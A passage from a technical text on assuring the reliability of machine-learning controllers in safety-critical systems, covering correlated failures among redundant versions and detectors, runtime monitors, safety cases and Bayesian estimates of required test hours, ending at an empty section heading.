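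For redundant hardware, engineers usually describe the dependence with a common-cause factor, β, the share of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. Two trip channels with a PFD of 10⁻² each would have a joint PFD of 10⁻⁴ if they failed independently. If β is 5%, common causes contribute 5 × 10⁻⁴, and the joint PFD is 5.9 × 10⁻⁴. A third identical channel would lower the joint PFD only to about 5 × 10⁻⁴.

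Channels that run different software no longer necessarily share every fault, but that doesn't make them independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote separately from one specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases in 1984.

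In Knight and Leveson's experiment, six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. At least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently at their individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some faults came from a shared misunderstanding. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system combining separate versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts. They did not conclude that separate versions are useless, and they warned that the result might not extend to other applications.

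*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. The agents used models from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Among the 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests, two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. Many programs calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

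When Ron and colleagues combined the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. But one program, with 10,469 failures, accounted for more than half of the original average, and the 95th percentile fell only from 429 to 419. Majority voting removes a fault that only one program has, but not a fault that two of the three share.

### Why hard inputs defeat several versions

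Eckhardt and Lee explained such results by assuming that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly chosen version, from all those that developers might have written, fails on demand *x*. The average PFD of a single version is the mean of θ over the operational profile, E[θ]. If two teams work separately, they both fail on demand *x* with probability θ(*x*)², so the average joint PFD is

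E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The variance is zero only if all demands are equally hard. Suppose a version fails on one demand in 100 on average, but half of all versions fail on each of the hardest 1% of demands. The joint PFD of two versions is then about one in 400 instead of one in 10,000. Even if the two teams work in complete isolation, their versions can fail together because both teams find the same demands hard.

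Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review this and related models. They treat a demand as the whole sequence of sensor readings through which it develops, and each program has a set of demands that it can't handle. Two programs fail together where these sets overlap. If the channels use different methods, the covariance between the difficulties of the demands for each method replaces the variance. The covariance can be negative if one method does well where the other does badly.

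The failure probabilities of two furnace networks trained on the same records would probably have a positive covariance, because those records would contain few cold starts. A network and a pressure switch are more likely to fail on different demands. Gleirscher and colleagues' calculation for freight trains multiplied the miss rates of six camera channels and left out the covariance term.

Testing cannot easily show that the covariance is small. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, consider three versions that each fail at 10⁻⁴ per hour, with joint failures at 10⁻⁵ per hour. A year of testing has about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed independence would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, more than 300 times too low. To measure joint failures directly,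 the engineer has to test the combination for as long as a single system with the same target.

### How often separately trained networks err together

Measurements on neural networks also show that errors tend to coincide. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several object detectors on images from a driving simulator. One detector made at least one error in 31.1% of images. In 22.9% of images, every one of the five detectors in the main test made at least one error. The published figures imply that a second detector erred in about 40% of images overall, but it erred in 93% of the images in which the first one did. Both erred in 29% of images, compared with the roughly 12% expected if their errors had been independent.

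This measure counts an image even if the detectors got different objects wrong. Nagao and Machida also counted errors by object, including false detections. By that count, the first detector was wrong on 19.4% of objects in an average image, and all five were wrong on 4.4%. Five independent detectors with the first one's error rate would all have been wrong on about 0.03%. Two detectors from the YOLO family were both wrong on about 15% of objects, compared with 7% for the best pair of different designs. When one network was run on images from five cameras up to 60 centimetres to either side of the centre, it got the same 9.7% of objects wrong in all five views.

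Some redundant systems stop when their channels disagree. This protects against two channels giving different wrong answers, but not against both giving the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In one set of answers from 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. The two best networks on the market may therefore be less diverse than their different names suggest.

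*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) also found more shared errors than independence would predict on every dataset it examined, and choosing language models from different families did little to reduce them. Language models differ greatly from furnace controllers, and all these error rates are thousands of times higher than a safety function could tolerate. It is unclear how much overlap would remain among very rare errors, but Eckhardt and Lee's model gives a reason to expect a lot, since developers tend to remove the easy errors first, leaving the hard inputs.

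Shared errors matter most when the final layer depends on what the networks perceive. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) concludes that failures of the driving policy, including its safety monitors, dominate the accident risk of an automated vehicle. In one experiment, the policy has a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ when perception works and 10⁻³ when it doesn't, and perception fails with probability 10⁻⁵. Perception failures then add only about 1% to the risk. If perception failed on 4.4% of hazards, the joint error rate of Nagao and Machida's five detectors, perception failures would add over 40 times as much risk as the policy's other failures.

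### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoided part of the dependence problem by making a different kind of claim about each of the two channels. Their idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might contain no design faults.

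Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Either can bring the plant to a safe state. Channel A has a PFD of *p*_A. Channel B is "perfect" if it will never fail in a safety-critical way, however long it runs, and *p*_B is the probability that it is imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed property of its design, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on the next demand. Therefore

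probability of system failure on demand ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

The product is valid here, unlike the product of two PFDs, because the bound already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Hard demands, which affect how often the two fail together, therefore can't make the result any worse.

An assessor doesn't know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and doubts about one may raise doubts about the other. If both channels rest on the same misunderstanding of what is dangerous, for instance, A may fail and B may be imperfect for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into a separate probability *C*, giving

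*C* + *P*_A × *P*_B,

where *P*_A and *P*_B are the assessor's own probabilities. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, which is also the limit that British nuclear regulators recommend for common-cause claims. With 10⁻³ for *P*_A and 10⁻² for *P*_B, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would only bring it down to just over 10⁻⁵, because *C* then accounts for nearly all of it.

A learned network could serve as channel A. In the furnace, it might recognise the early signs of a gas build-up, with a simple pressure and flame interlock as channel B. As with the door openings, about 3,000 representative demands without a failure would support a PFD of 10⁻³ for the network. The network couldn't realistically serve as channel B, because its developers expect some errors to remain. If testing or analysis finds a fault in B, it can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby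 require the whole channel to be replaced. A proof that B meets its specification isn't enough to support the claim, because the specification may be wrong. Hardware failures need a separate calculation.

Littlewood and Rushby apply similar reasoning to a monitor that supervises a complex controller. If the furnace controller fails dangerously at 10⁻⁴ per hour and its monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the bound on the combined rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, before common causes and hardware failures. A trip system with a PFD of 10⁻² gives the same figure, but its risk is different because it misses about one demand in 100. The monitor has a 99% chance of never missing a demand through a design fault, and a 1% chance of being flawed in every furnace that has it. If it is flawed, a manufacturer with 1,000 such furnaces would, in the worst case, see a hazard every ten hours.

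Assessors can also state a bound on each channel's probability of failure separately from their doubt that the bound holds. Littlewood and Rushby report a later result by Littlewood and Povyakalo that doesn't require the assessor's beliefs about the two channels to be independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% confident that the system's PFD is below 10⁻⁸. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, which may have faults but fails too rarely for them to matter in practice.

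### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some monitors check the controller's inputs instead of the furnace. An out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm when the readings look unlike the training data, so that the furnace can stop before the controller makes a mistake. In a reliability calculation, it plays the same part as a self-test that looks for broken hardware. Its coverage is the share of dangerous failures that it catches in time, and

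undetected dangerous failure rate = (1 − coverage) × dangerous failure rate.

The detector needs 90% coverage to reduce a controller's dangerous failure rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. Measured coverage can be far lower. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested several monitors on a vision system for landing aircraft, which had a hazard score of 0.202 without a monitor. Two monitors used together, one checking for conditions outside the approved operating range and the other for unfamiliar images, lowered the score by 0.074, leaving 0.127. This amounts to coverage of about 37%. They also reduced availability by 0.275, nearly four times the safety gain, largely through false alarms. With 37% coverage, the furnace controller's rate would fall only from 10⁻⁴ to 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

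The detector for unfamiliar images did much better on images that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. It reacted to most kinds of corruption, and little hazard remained. A corrupted image looks unusual, so a detector of unusual images will probably catch it. But a network can also be wrong about an image that looks ordinary, which would not trigger the detector. Developers who measure coverage only on corrupted images may therefore overestimate it.

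Developers seldom have enough real failures to measure a monitor's coverage, the share of dangerous failures it detects. Showing 99% coverage at 95% confidence takes about 300 representative dangerous failures, all detected. A controller that fails dangerously at 10⁻⁴ per hour would take about 3 million hours to produce that many, so developers have to create anomalies to test the monitor. Suppose it catches 99% of these anomalies and of the real failures that resemble them, but only 20% of other kinds, which make up a fifth of real failures. Its true coverage is then about 83%, and the undetected failure rate is about 17 times what the developers calculated.

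Lowering the alarm threshold raises coverage but causes more false alarms. A detector that checks the furnace readings ten times a second and wrongly flags one normal reading in a million will raise a false alarm every 28 hours on average, if these errors are independent. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) judges a monitor by the safety it adds, the hazard it leaves and how much it reduces availability. An ideal monitor would intervene only when the network's output is wrong and dangerous.

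### When stopping is not safe

A trip helps only if the system has a safe state to go to. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* lists at least one guaranteed safe state among the conditions for their result. A furnace has one, since the fuel can be shut off. But someone then has to restart it, which involves clearing old gas and lighting the burners. If one restart in 100,000 goes dangerously wrong, a false alarm every 28 hours adds 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, more than a third of a 10⁻⁶ target. Operators restarting the furnace almost every day may also be tempted to disable the detector.

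Redundancy can make unnecessary trips more common. If either of two channels can stop the furnace, protection is lost only when both fail dangerously, but a false alarm from either causes a trip. Designers often use three channels instead and require two to agree. With a PFD of 10⁻² per channel and a common-cause factor of 5%, the overall PFD rises from 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ with two channels to about 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ with three. This small loss of protection is usually acceptable because a false alarm in one channel no longer stops production.

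Suppressing alarms can also defeat a monitor's independence. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines on a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005, although it had plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier. A fault in that computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the aircraft's warning computer discarded its warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms, because a working fuel computer could determine the levels more accurately. The investigators recommended letting the separate device always trigger the warning.

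An aircraft in flight cannot safely shut down, and a car that stops in a motorway lane may create a new hazard, so their fallback has to keep operating. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes object detection that continues at reduced performance when image quality drops, giving up some general accuracy to avoid the most critical errors. Such a fallback has its own dangerous failure rate, which engineers have to measure in the poor conditions that trigger it. It may also share the main detector's training data and camera, which would make the two likely to fail on the same inputs.

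## What qualitative evidence is worth

Much of the evidence a developer gives an assessor is a description, without failure counts, of how the team defined the operating conditions, collected the furnace records, trained the network and reviewed the result. Such evidence can show that a test measured the right thing, and it sometimes exposes a fault that no practical test would find. But by itself it is weak support for any particular failure rate.

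### From development methods to a failure rate

Under IEC 61508, a developer who meets all the requirements for SIL 2 may claim the SIL 2 failure rate, although Ladkin knew of no study linking the recommended techniques to the rates. Civil aviation's software standard, DO-178C, also grades development into levels, but it states that reaching a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, 2022). Aircraft still have numerical targets. Littlewood and Strigini said in effect in 1993 that aviation regulators require a very low failure probability that nobody can demonstrate, so they certify the software by some other, insufficient method.

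In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still had not agreed on what building to a SIL shows about the finished system. Nobody was recording even basic data, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

They also argued that the standards use development practices to support the wrong kind of claim. Practices that prevent, find or rule out faults are evidence that a program may have no faults. If a fault remains, they don't show how often it will be triggered. Good development therefore supports a probability of perfection, like the one Littlewood and Rushby used for their simple channel, rather than a bound on the failure rate such as 10⁻⁵ per hour. The developers of a learned controller expect some errors to remain, so its probability of perfection is close to zero however carefully they worked.

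### Twenty successes in a row

A company might argue from its record instead: every controller it has built with this method has met its target, so the next one will too. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much such a record is worth. Let *p* be the probability that the method succeeds on any one project, and suppose the assessor starts in ignorance, treating all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of *n* successes in *n* projects is *pⁿ*, so the probability that the next project also succeeds is

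∫ *pⁿ*⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫ *pⁿ* d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

After 20 successes this is 21/22, or 95.5%. Reaching 99% would take 98 successes.

The remaining chance of one in 22 matters a great deal. Suppose that controllers from successful projects fail dangerously at exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour and those from unsuccessful ones at 10⁻³. The expected rate for the next controller is then

21/22 × 10⁻⁵ + 1/22 × 10⁻³ = 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

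more than five times the target.

Even 95.5% is probably too high. To know that a past project succeeded, the company needs about 300,000 failure-free hours from that controller, or six million hours for all twenty. Most companies would count a project as a success because nothing had gone wrong yet. The formula also treats the projects as independent trials with the same *p*. Littlewood and Strigini ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a fly-by-wire system, and point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. A company that has trained twenty networks for heat-treating furnaces would have the same difficulty judging how similar its first glass furnace project is to those.

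An assessor who already trusts the method will be more than 95.5% confident, but little of that confidence will come from the twenty successes. Littlewood and Strigini thought such trust was seldom justified, because people have made strong claims for many development methods without much data. They expected a good process record to add something to a long failure-free test, but not a dramatic amount.

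### Evidence about data, training and behaviour

The methods for learned systems have even shorter track records than those for ordinary software. They are useful mainly for showing what evidence to ask for. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) goes through the engineering process step by step and covers most of the evidence a furnace owner could request.

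| Evidence | Doubt it can remove | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of operating conditions | The test may have covered different situations from those at the plant | Validity of the test |
| Data coverage and labelling | The network may have learned from missing or wrong examples | The rate, without giving a number |
| Training controls | The tested network may differ from the installed one, or may have seen the test data | Validity of the test |
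| Robustness tests | Small disturbances may cause failures | The rate, for the disturbances tried |
| Explanation of behaviour | The network may rely on a coincidence in the records | Validity of the test |
| Independent review | The developers may have overlooked or misreported something | Neither directly, only trust in the other evidence |

For the furnace, the operating conditions would include the permitted loads, gas compositions and number of burners in service. The National Academies also want a detector that recognises when the system leaves these conditions. In a self-driving car, the detector may depend on machine learning, for example to recognise fog, and will then also make errors. A furnace can use a simpler detector, since a gas analyser with a fixed limit can detect most changes in the fuel.

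Because the training examples take the place of a written specification, developers should decide in advance how many examples each scenario needs and how they should vary. They can estimate the number by training the network on growing amounts of data and plotting its accuracy. This curve is useful at an error rate of one in 100, but at one in a million each point would need millions of test cases. Safety also depends on the network interpolating sensibly between the examples, which is hard to ensure for some kinds of network.

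The labels need checking too. In image recognition, people draw a box around each object and name it, and they make mistakes. In the furnace records, the label for each set of readings is the valve setting that the old program or an operator used. If the old program supplied too little air during cold starts, the network will learn to do the same. Correcting those records should lower the dangerous failure rate, but only a test can show by how much.

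Training controls are mostly records of which data went into which version and whether anybody changed the network after the test. They also keep the test data separate from the training data. If developers test the network on the same door openings they trained it on, a perfect score is worth little. One training choice, which error to minimise, affects the failure rate itself. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which sacrifices accuracy in rare situations for accuracy in common ones. Developers can counter this by giving more weight to errors that do more harm.

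Robustness tests, such as adding noise to the thermometer readings, produce failure counts but not rates per hour. They do show how large a disturbance to the controller must be to become dangerous.

Explanations can reveal faults that almost no amount of testing would find. The National Academies cite a network that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. Similarly, if operators always load a furnace at 6:00 and 14:00, when the shifts change, its controller may learn to adjust the air by the clock instead of by the door sensor. It would pass every test under that shift pattern, even one lasting 300,000 hours, but might fail in the first week of a new pattern. An engineer could find the fault in an afternoon by changing the clock input and watching whether the valves respond. But analysing a whole network this way is laborious, and the National Academies list scalable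 explanation methods among the gaps in current research.

The National Academies recommend independent review by a separate team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own test data. They regard good agreement between teams as an important sign that the requirements are valid. But in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who had worked separately still shared some misunderstandings, so teams can also agree because they have all forgotten the same thing, such as draughts.

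Developers cannot remove some doubts. Anyone who tests a detector of unfamiliar inputs must assume that the test examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the system will meet in use, and the National Academies state that nobody can check this assumption beforehand.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It is where a developer has to explain what each document is for. Several frameworks now help developers of learned systems to write one:

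- AMLAS, a method that the University of York published in 2021, divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage has an argument template for the developer to fill in.
- UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, prescribes few specific tests. It lists the topics that a safety case has to address and requires evidence and reasoning for every claim.
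- ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the existing safety standards for road vehicles to AI components, including their data and their monitoring in service.

None of them has a rule for converting a completed argument into a failure rate.

Assurance 2.0, developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, applies to any critical system and focuses on the reasoning. Each step of an argument connects a claim to the subclaims that support it. A sideclaim states the conditions under which the step is valid, and a defeater is a reason the argument might be wrong. For the furnace controller with the SIL 2 trip system, a short argument might run as follows.

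**Claim:** At this plant, the controller fails dangerously less than 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, with 95% confidence.

- **Test record:** The controller ran for 150,000 hours on other furnaces without an observed dangerous failure.
- **Same conditions:** This plant has the same operational profile as those furnaces.
- **Detection:** The instruments on those furnaces would have recorded any dangerous failure.
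- **Same controller:** The network installed here is identical to the tested one.
- **Sideclaim:** The failure rate was constant during the test and will stay so, and the furnaces were independent enough for their hours to be added together.

The test record is the only quantitative evidence in the argument. The rest depends on qualitative evidence, and if any of that is false, the 150,000 hours of testing no longer support the claim.

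The most serious defeater is that the new plant's operational profile may differ from the old plant's in a way that nobody measured. For example, a draught from a loading gate may cause the controller to fail. More operating hours on the old furnaces would not reveal this problem, because none of them has such a gate. The owner can measure draughts at both plants, but cannot measure every other way in which the plants might differ.

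In Assurance 2.0, engineers have to either refute a defeater or show that the remaining doubt poses a negligible risk. The second option is more realistic here if the trip system can handle any combination of valve settings. With a PFD of 0.005, it stops 199 of every 200 dangerous controller failures, so the owner would probably notice an unexpected number of trips long before an explosion.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, also recommend checking how well a piece of evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure, due to I. J. Good, is

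log [P(evidence if the claim is true) ÷ P(evidence if it is false)].

Suppose that 95% of good controllers and 90% of bad ones come with a complete data-coverage report. These percentages are invented, and no developer has real ones. A good controller is then only 1.06 times as likely as a bad one to have the report, so seeing it would raise an assessor's confidence that the controller is good from 50% to 51%. A controller with a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour is about 15 times as likely as one with a rate of 10⁻⁵ to complete 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, so that record would raise confidence in the better controller from 50% to 94%. A document that every project produces, good or bad, cannot be strong evidence. A report that could have gone badly, such as the result of the clock experiment, is stronger evidence.

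### Two attempts to calculate with judgement

In 2024, a group of developers and safety assessors built a small neural network, called a self-enforcing network, to estimate which SIL a system can achieve from the requirements it fulfils. They chose 44 requirements, including robustness, test data quality, explainability and hazard analysis. Experts described four reference systems, one for each of SIL 1, 2 and 3 and one unsuitable for safety functions, by how fully each should meet every requirement. The user rates a new system in the same way, and the network identifies which reference system it most resembles.

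The developers validated the network only by entering the four reference systems and checking that it recognised each one. They also tried four examples. The network assigned SIL 3 to a rule-based program, SIL 2 to a deterministic network with explanations, and "unsuitable" to a deep-learning system without explanations. For a deep-learning system with some work on explanations, one of the network's two similarity measures indicated SIL 1 and the other "unsuitable".

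No failure data entered the model, so its output summarizes the experts' opinions and does not estimate a failure rate. The experts had rated deep learning at zero in the SIL 3 reference system, based on their reading of IEC 61508, so deep learning was already likely to score poorly. A similarity score also lets strengths make up for omissions. The deterministic network reached SIL 2 even though it did not meet the requirement for a hazard and risk analysis at all, and an assessor would end the assessment at that omission. The developers acknowledge that a broader group of experts should set the ratings. The tool could still be useful as a checklist that shows what is missing.

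Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, start from observed successes and failures. They have in mind data from shadow mode, in which a learned component receives live inputs and computes its outputs, but something else controls the equipment. Their method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate record for each. It expresses each record in subjective logic, a form of probability that sets aside a share for what nobody knows yet. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

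belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

The expected probability of success is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. Experts can supply a different starting opinion. The method then combines the situations into one overall figure, weighting each by how often it occurs.

Herd and colleagues first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates approached the true values. They then tested an object detector on 10,000 labelled driving images. It found 65% of the people overall, but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The expected value for fog was 25%, with an uncertainty of 0.083, about a thousand times that of the pooled figure. The overall average had hidden both the poor performance and the lack of data. When the researchers deliberately assigned some clear-weather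 results to the foggy category, the estimate for fog became too high, so the method depends on recognising the situation correctly.

These tests support the claim that separate records are more informative than one average. They included no real shadow-mode data and no expert opinion, so combining the two remains untested. The detector also missed about a third of the people, an error rate far above any safety target.

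The starting opinion matters much more at low failure rates. With the default settings, twenty successes without a failure give an expected success probability of 21/22, exactly Littlewood and Strigini's result. Suppose a fleet of furnaces runs for 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, and the engineers count each hour as one success. As a single record, this gives an expected failure probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If they divide the same hours equally among 100 situations, each situation has 3,000 successes and an expected failure probability of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the overall figure is the same. This is 33 times the limit of 10⁻⁵. The increase comes entirely from assuming, separately for each situation, that failure and success are equally likely until the data show otherwise. To avoid it, experts would have to justify a better starting opinion for each situation.

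Shadow mode also suits a detector better than a furnace controller. Engineers can compare a detector's output with what was in the image. But if the learned controller proposes a valve setting that the old program does not carry out, nobody sees how that setting would have affected the furnace.

### Whether to put numbers on judgement

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed methods that calculate confidence in a safety argument from confidence in its parts. They found that proponents usually presented one example with a plausible result, rather than an experiment or a historical study. They showed that the methods could also produce implausible results, and concluded that nobody should recommend them for decisions about critical systems without further validation.

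Bloomfield and Rushby have since abandoned one of their own calculations of this kind as a general method. It multiplied the confidence in all the subclaims or, more cautiously, subtracted the sum of the doubts from 100%. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the five supporting statements in the furnace argument, the first calculation gives 77% and the second gives 75%. With twenty such statements, they give 36% and 0%. A more detailed argument therefore always looks worse, even if the extra statements are meant to support each other. In their new method, the assessor first considers why a claim has several subclaims. If two kinds of evidence address the same concern in different ways, confidence can rise instead of fall. They report that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method, but that is much weaker support than evidence that its numbers match how systems perform.

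They still want numbers only as a last step, after the logic is sound and critics have looked for defeaters. Their two historical examples illustrate the risks of vague words and of relying on numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather.

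Daniels and Tudor object to any use of failure rates for software. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. For a single unit, the statistical bound is correct. That many failure-free hours support an upper bound of 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour at 95% confidence, and a fault that appears once every four years has a rate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. But a fleet of 100 units would have logged 3.5 million hours by then and supported a bound 33 times lower than the actual rate, because every unit would fail on the same day. A reviewer who asked how the program handles dates would have found the fault at once.

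That example is a good argument for qualitative evidence, but it doesn't show that engineers can do without numbers. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider probabilities for design faults a dangerous temptation to self-delusion and would prefer better practices without a figure. They reply that somebody still has to decide which practices are better by asking which ones lead to fewer accidents. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) add in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so expert judgement will remain part of the case whether or not anyone writes it down as a probability. Writing the judgement down at least allows another assessor to disagree with it.

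The National Academies put more weight on the design of the whole system. Their report, which reflects knowledge at the end of 2024, compares the best accuracy it cites on a standard image benchmark, 97%, with a common safety requirement of 10⁻⁹, and concludes that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy is a share of images and the requirement is usually a rate per hour. The furnace target is also 10,000 times less strict than 10⁻⁹. But the remedy they recommend, adding safeguards that make up for the learned part's errors, still suits the furnace. They also call for an independent body to analyse incidents and near misses in service. If that body also recorded how each system was developed, it could start collecting the data on which methods lead to which failure rates, which Littlewood and Strigini found missing.

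## Combining test hours with other evidence, before and after an update

An assessor who has good reason to trust a controller should need fewer test hours than one who knows nothing about it. If the assessor is 90% sure that the furnace controller fails dangerously at most once in a million hours, a Bayesian calculation reduces the failure-free hours needed for a claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour from 300,000 to about 83,000. This reduction depends on how well the assessor can justify the 90%. It can disappear if the controller fails once, if the developers retrain it, or if the plant starts operating differently.

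### The risk in an ordinary prior

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution, for which engineers usually choose a convenient formula such as the gamma distribution. This choice has little effect on the result once many failures have been observed, but with few or none, the result can depend on parts of the prior that nobody considered.

Suppose two assessors are both 90% sure that the furnace controller's rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The first assigns the remaining 10% to a rate of 10⁻³, and the second assigns it to a rate just above 10⁻⁵. After 30,000 failure-free hours, the first assessor is practically certain that the rate is below 10⁻⁵, because a controller with a rate of 10⁻³ would almost surely have failed by then. The second is only 92% sure. They may have had the same evidence before the test, and neither could justify their choice of rate for the remaining 10%.

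In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports, instead of choosing a single prior. The method then covers every prior consistent with those probabilities and gives the result least favourable to the claim.

The choice of prior can change the required amount of testing about tenfold. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered a protection system that must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every probability of failure on demand (PFD) from 0 to 1 as equally likely, this takes 4,602 demands without a failure. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to PFDs below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴,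 and above 10⁻⁴. The worst prior with those same probabilities requires 46,861 demands. It places nearly all the probability at a PFD of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, where the software is slightly too unreliable but takes a long time to fail in a test. The result covers software that acts on demand, and Salako and Muhammad caution that continuous operation may behave differently.

### The worst case when nothing has failed

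Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, derived the worst case for a claim about a failure rate. Their theorem uses three quantities:

- *p* is the required bound, here 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- ε is the engineering goal, a stricter rate that the developers aimed for, here 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- θ is the assessor's confidence, before the test, that the controller meets the goal.

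The proof starts with any prior that gives rates up to ε a total probability of θ, and makes it steadily worse for the claim. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, could lie between ε and *p* or above *p*. Rates between ε and *p* satisfy the claim, so the worst prior puts all of 1 − θ above *p*. It puts it only just above *p*, where an unacceptable controller has the best chance of passing the test. Finally, it moves all of θ up to ε, where an acceptable controller has the worst chance of passing. Only two possible rates are left. Zhao and colleagues count miles driven. In hours, the confidence in the claim after *T* failure-free hours is at least

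θe^(−ε*T*) ÷ [θe^(−ε*T*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pT*)].

Setting this equal to the required confidence *C* and solving for the time gives

*T* = ln[*C*(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − *C*)θ)] ÷ (*p* − ε).

For 95% confidence, *C*/(1 − *C*) is 19. With θ = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(19/9) = 0.747, and dividing by 9 × 10⁻⁶ gives 83,000 hours.

| Confidence in the goal before the test (θ) | Failure-free hours for 10⁻⁵ at 95% |
|---|---|
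| 0.1 | 571,000 |
| 0.5 | 327,000 |
| 0.8 | 173,000 |
| 0.9 | 83,000 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The classical bound requires 300,000 hours, so the method saves time only if θ is above about 0.56. Unlike classical confidence, the Bayesian figure is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's starting beliefs.

If θ stays the same, a stricter goal of ε = 10⁻⁷ reduces the required test hours only from 83,000 to 75,000. A looser goal of ε = 5 × 10⁻⁶ raises them to 149,000, because an acceptable and an unacceptable controller are then harder to tell apart. No number of failure-free hours can support a bound below ε, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the failure rate is lower than that.

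Kalra and Paddock calculated that a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues compared this with their own method, which requires 69 million miles if the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

### Where 90% confidence could come from

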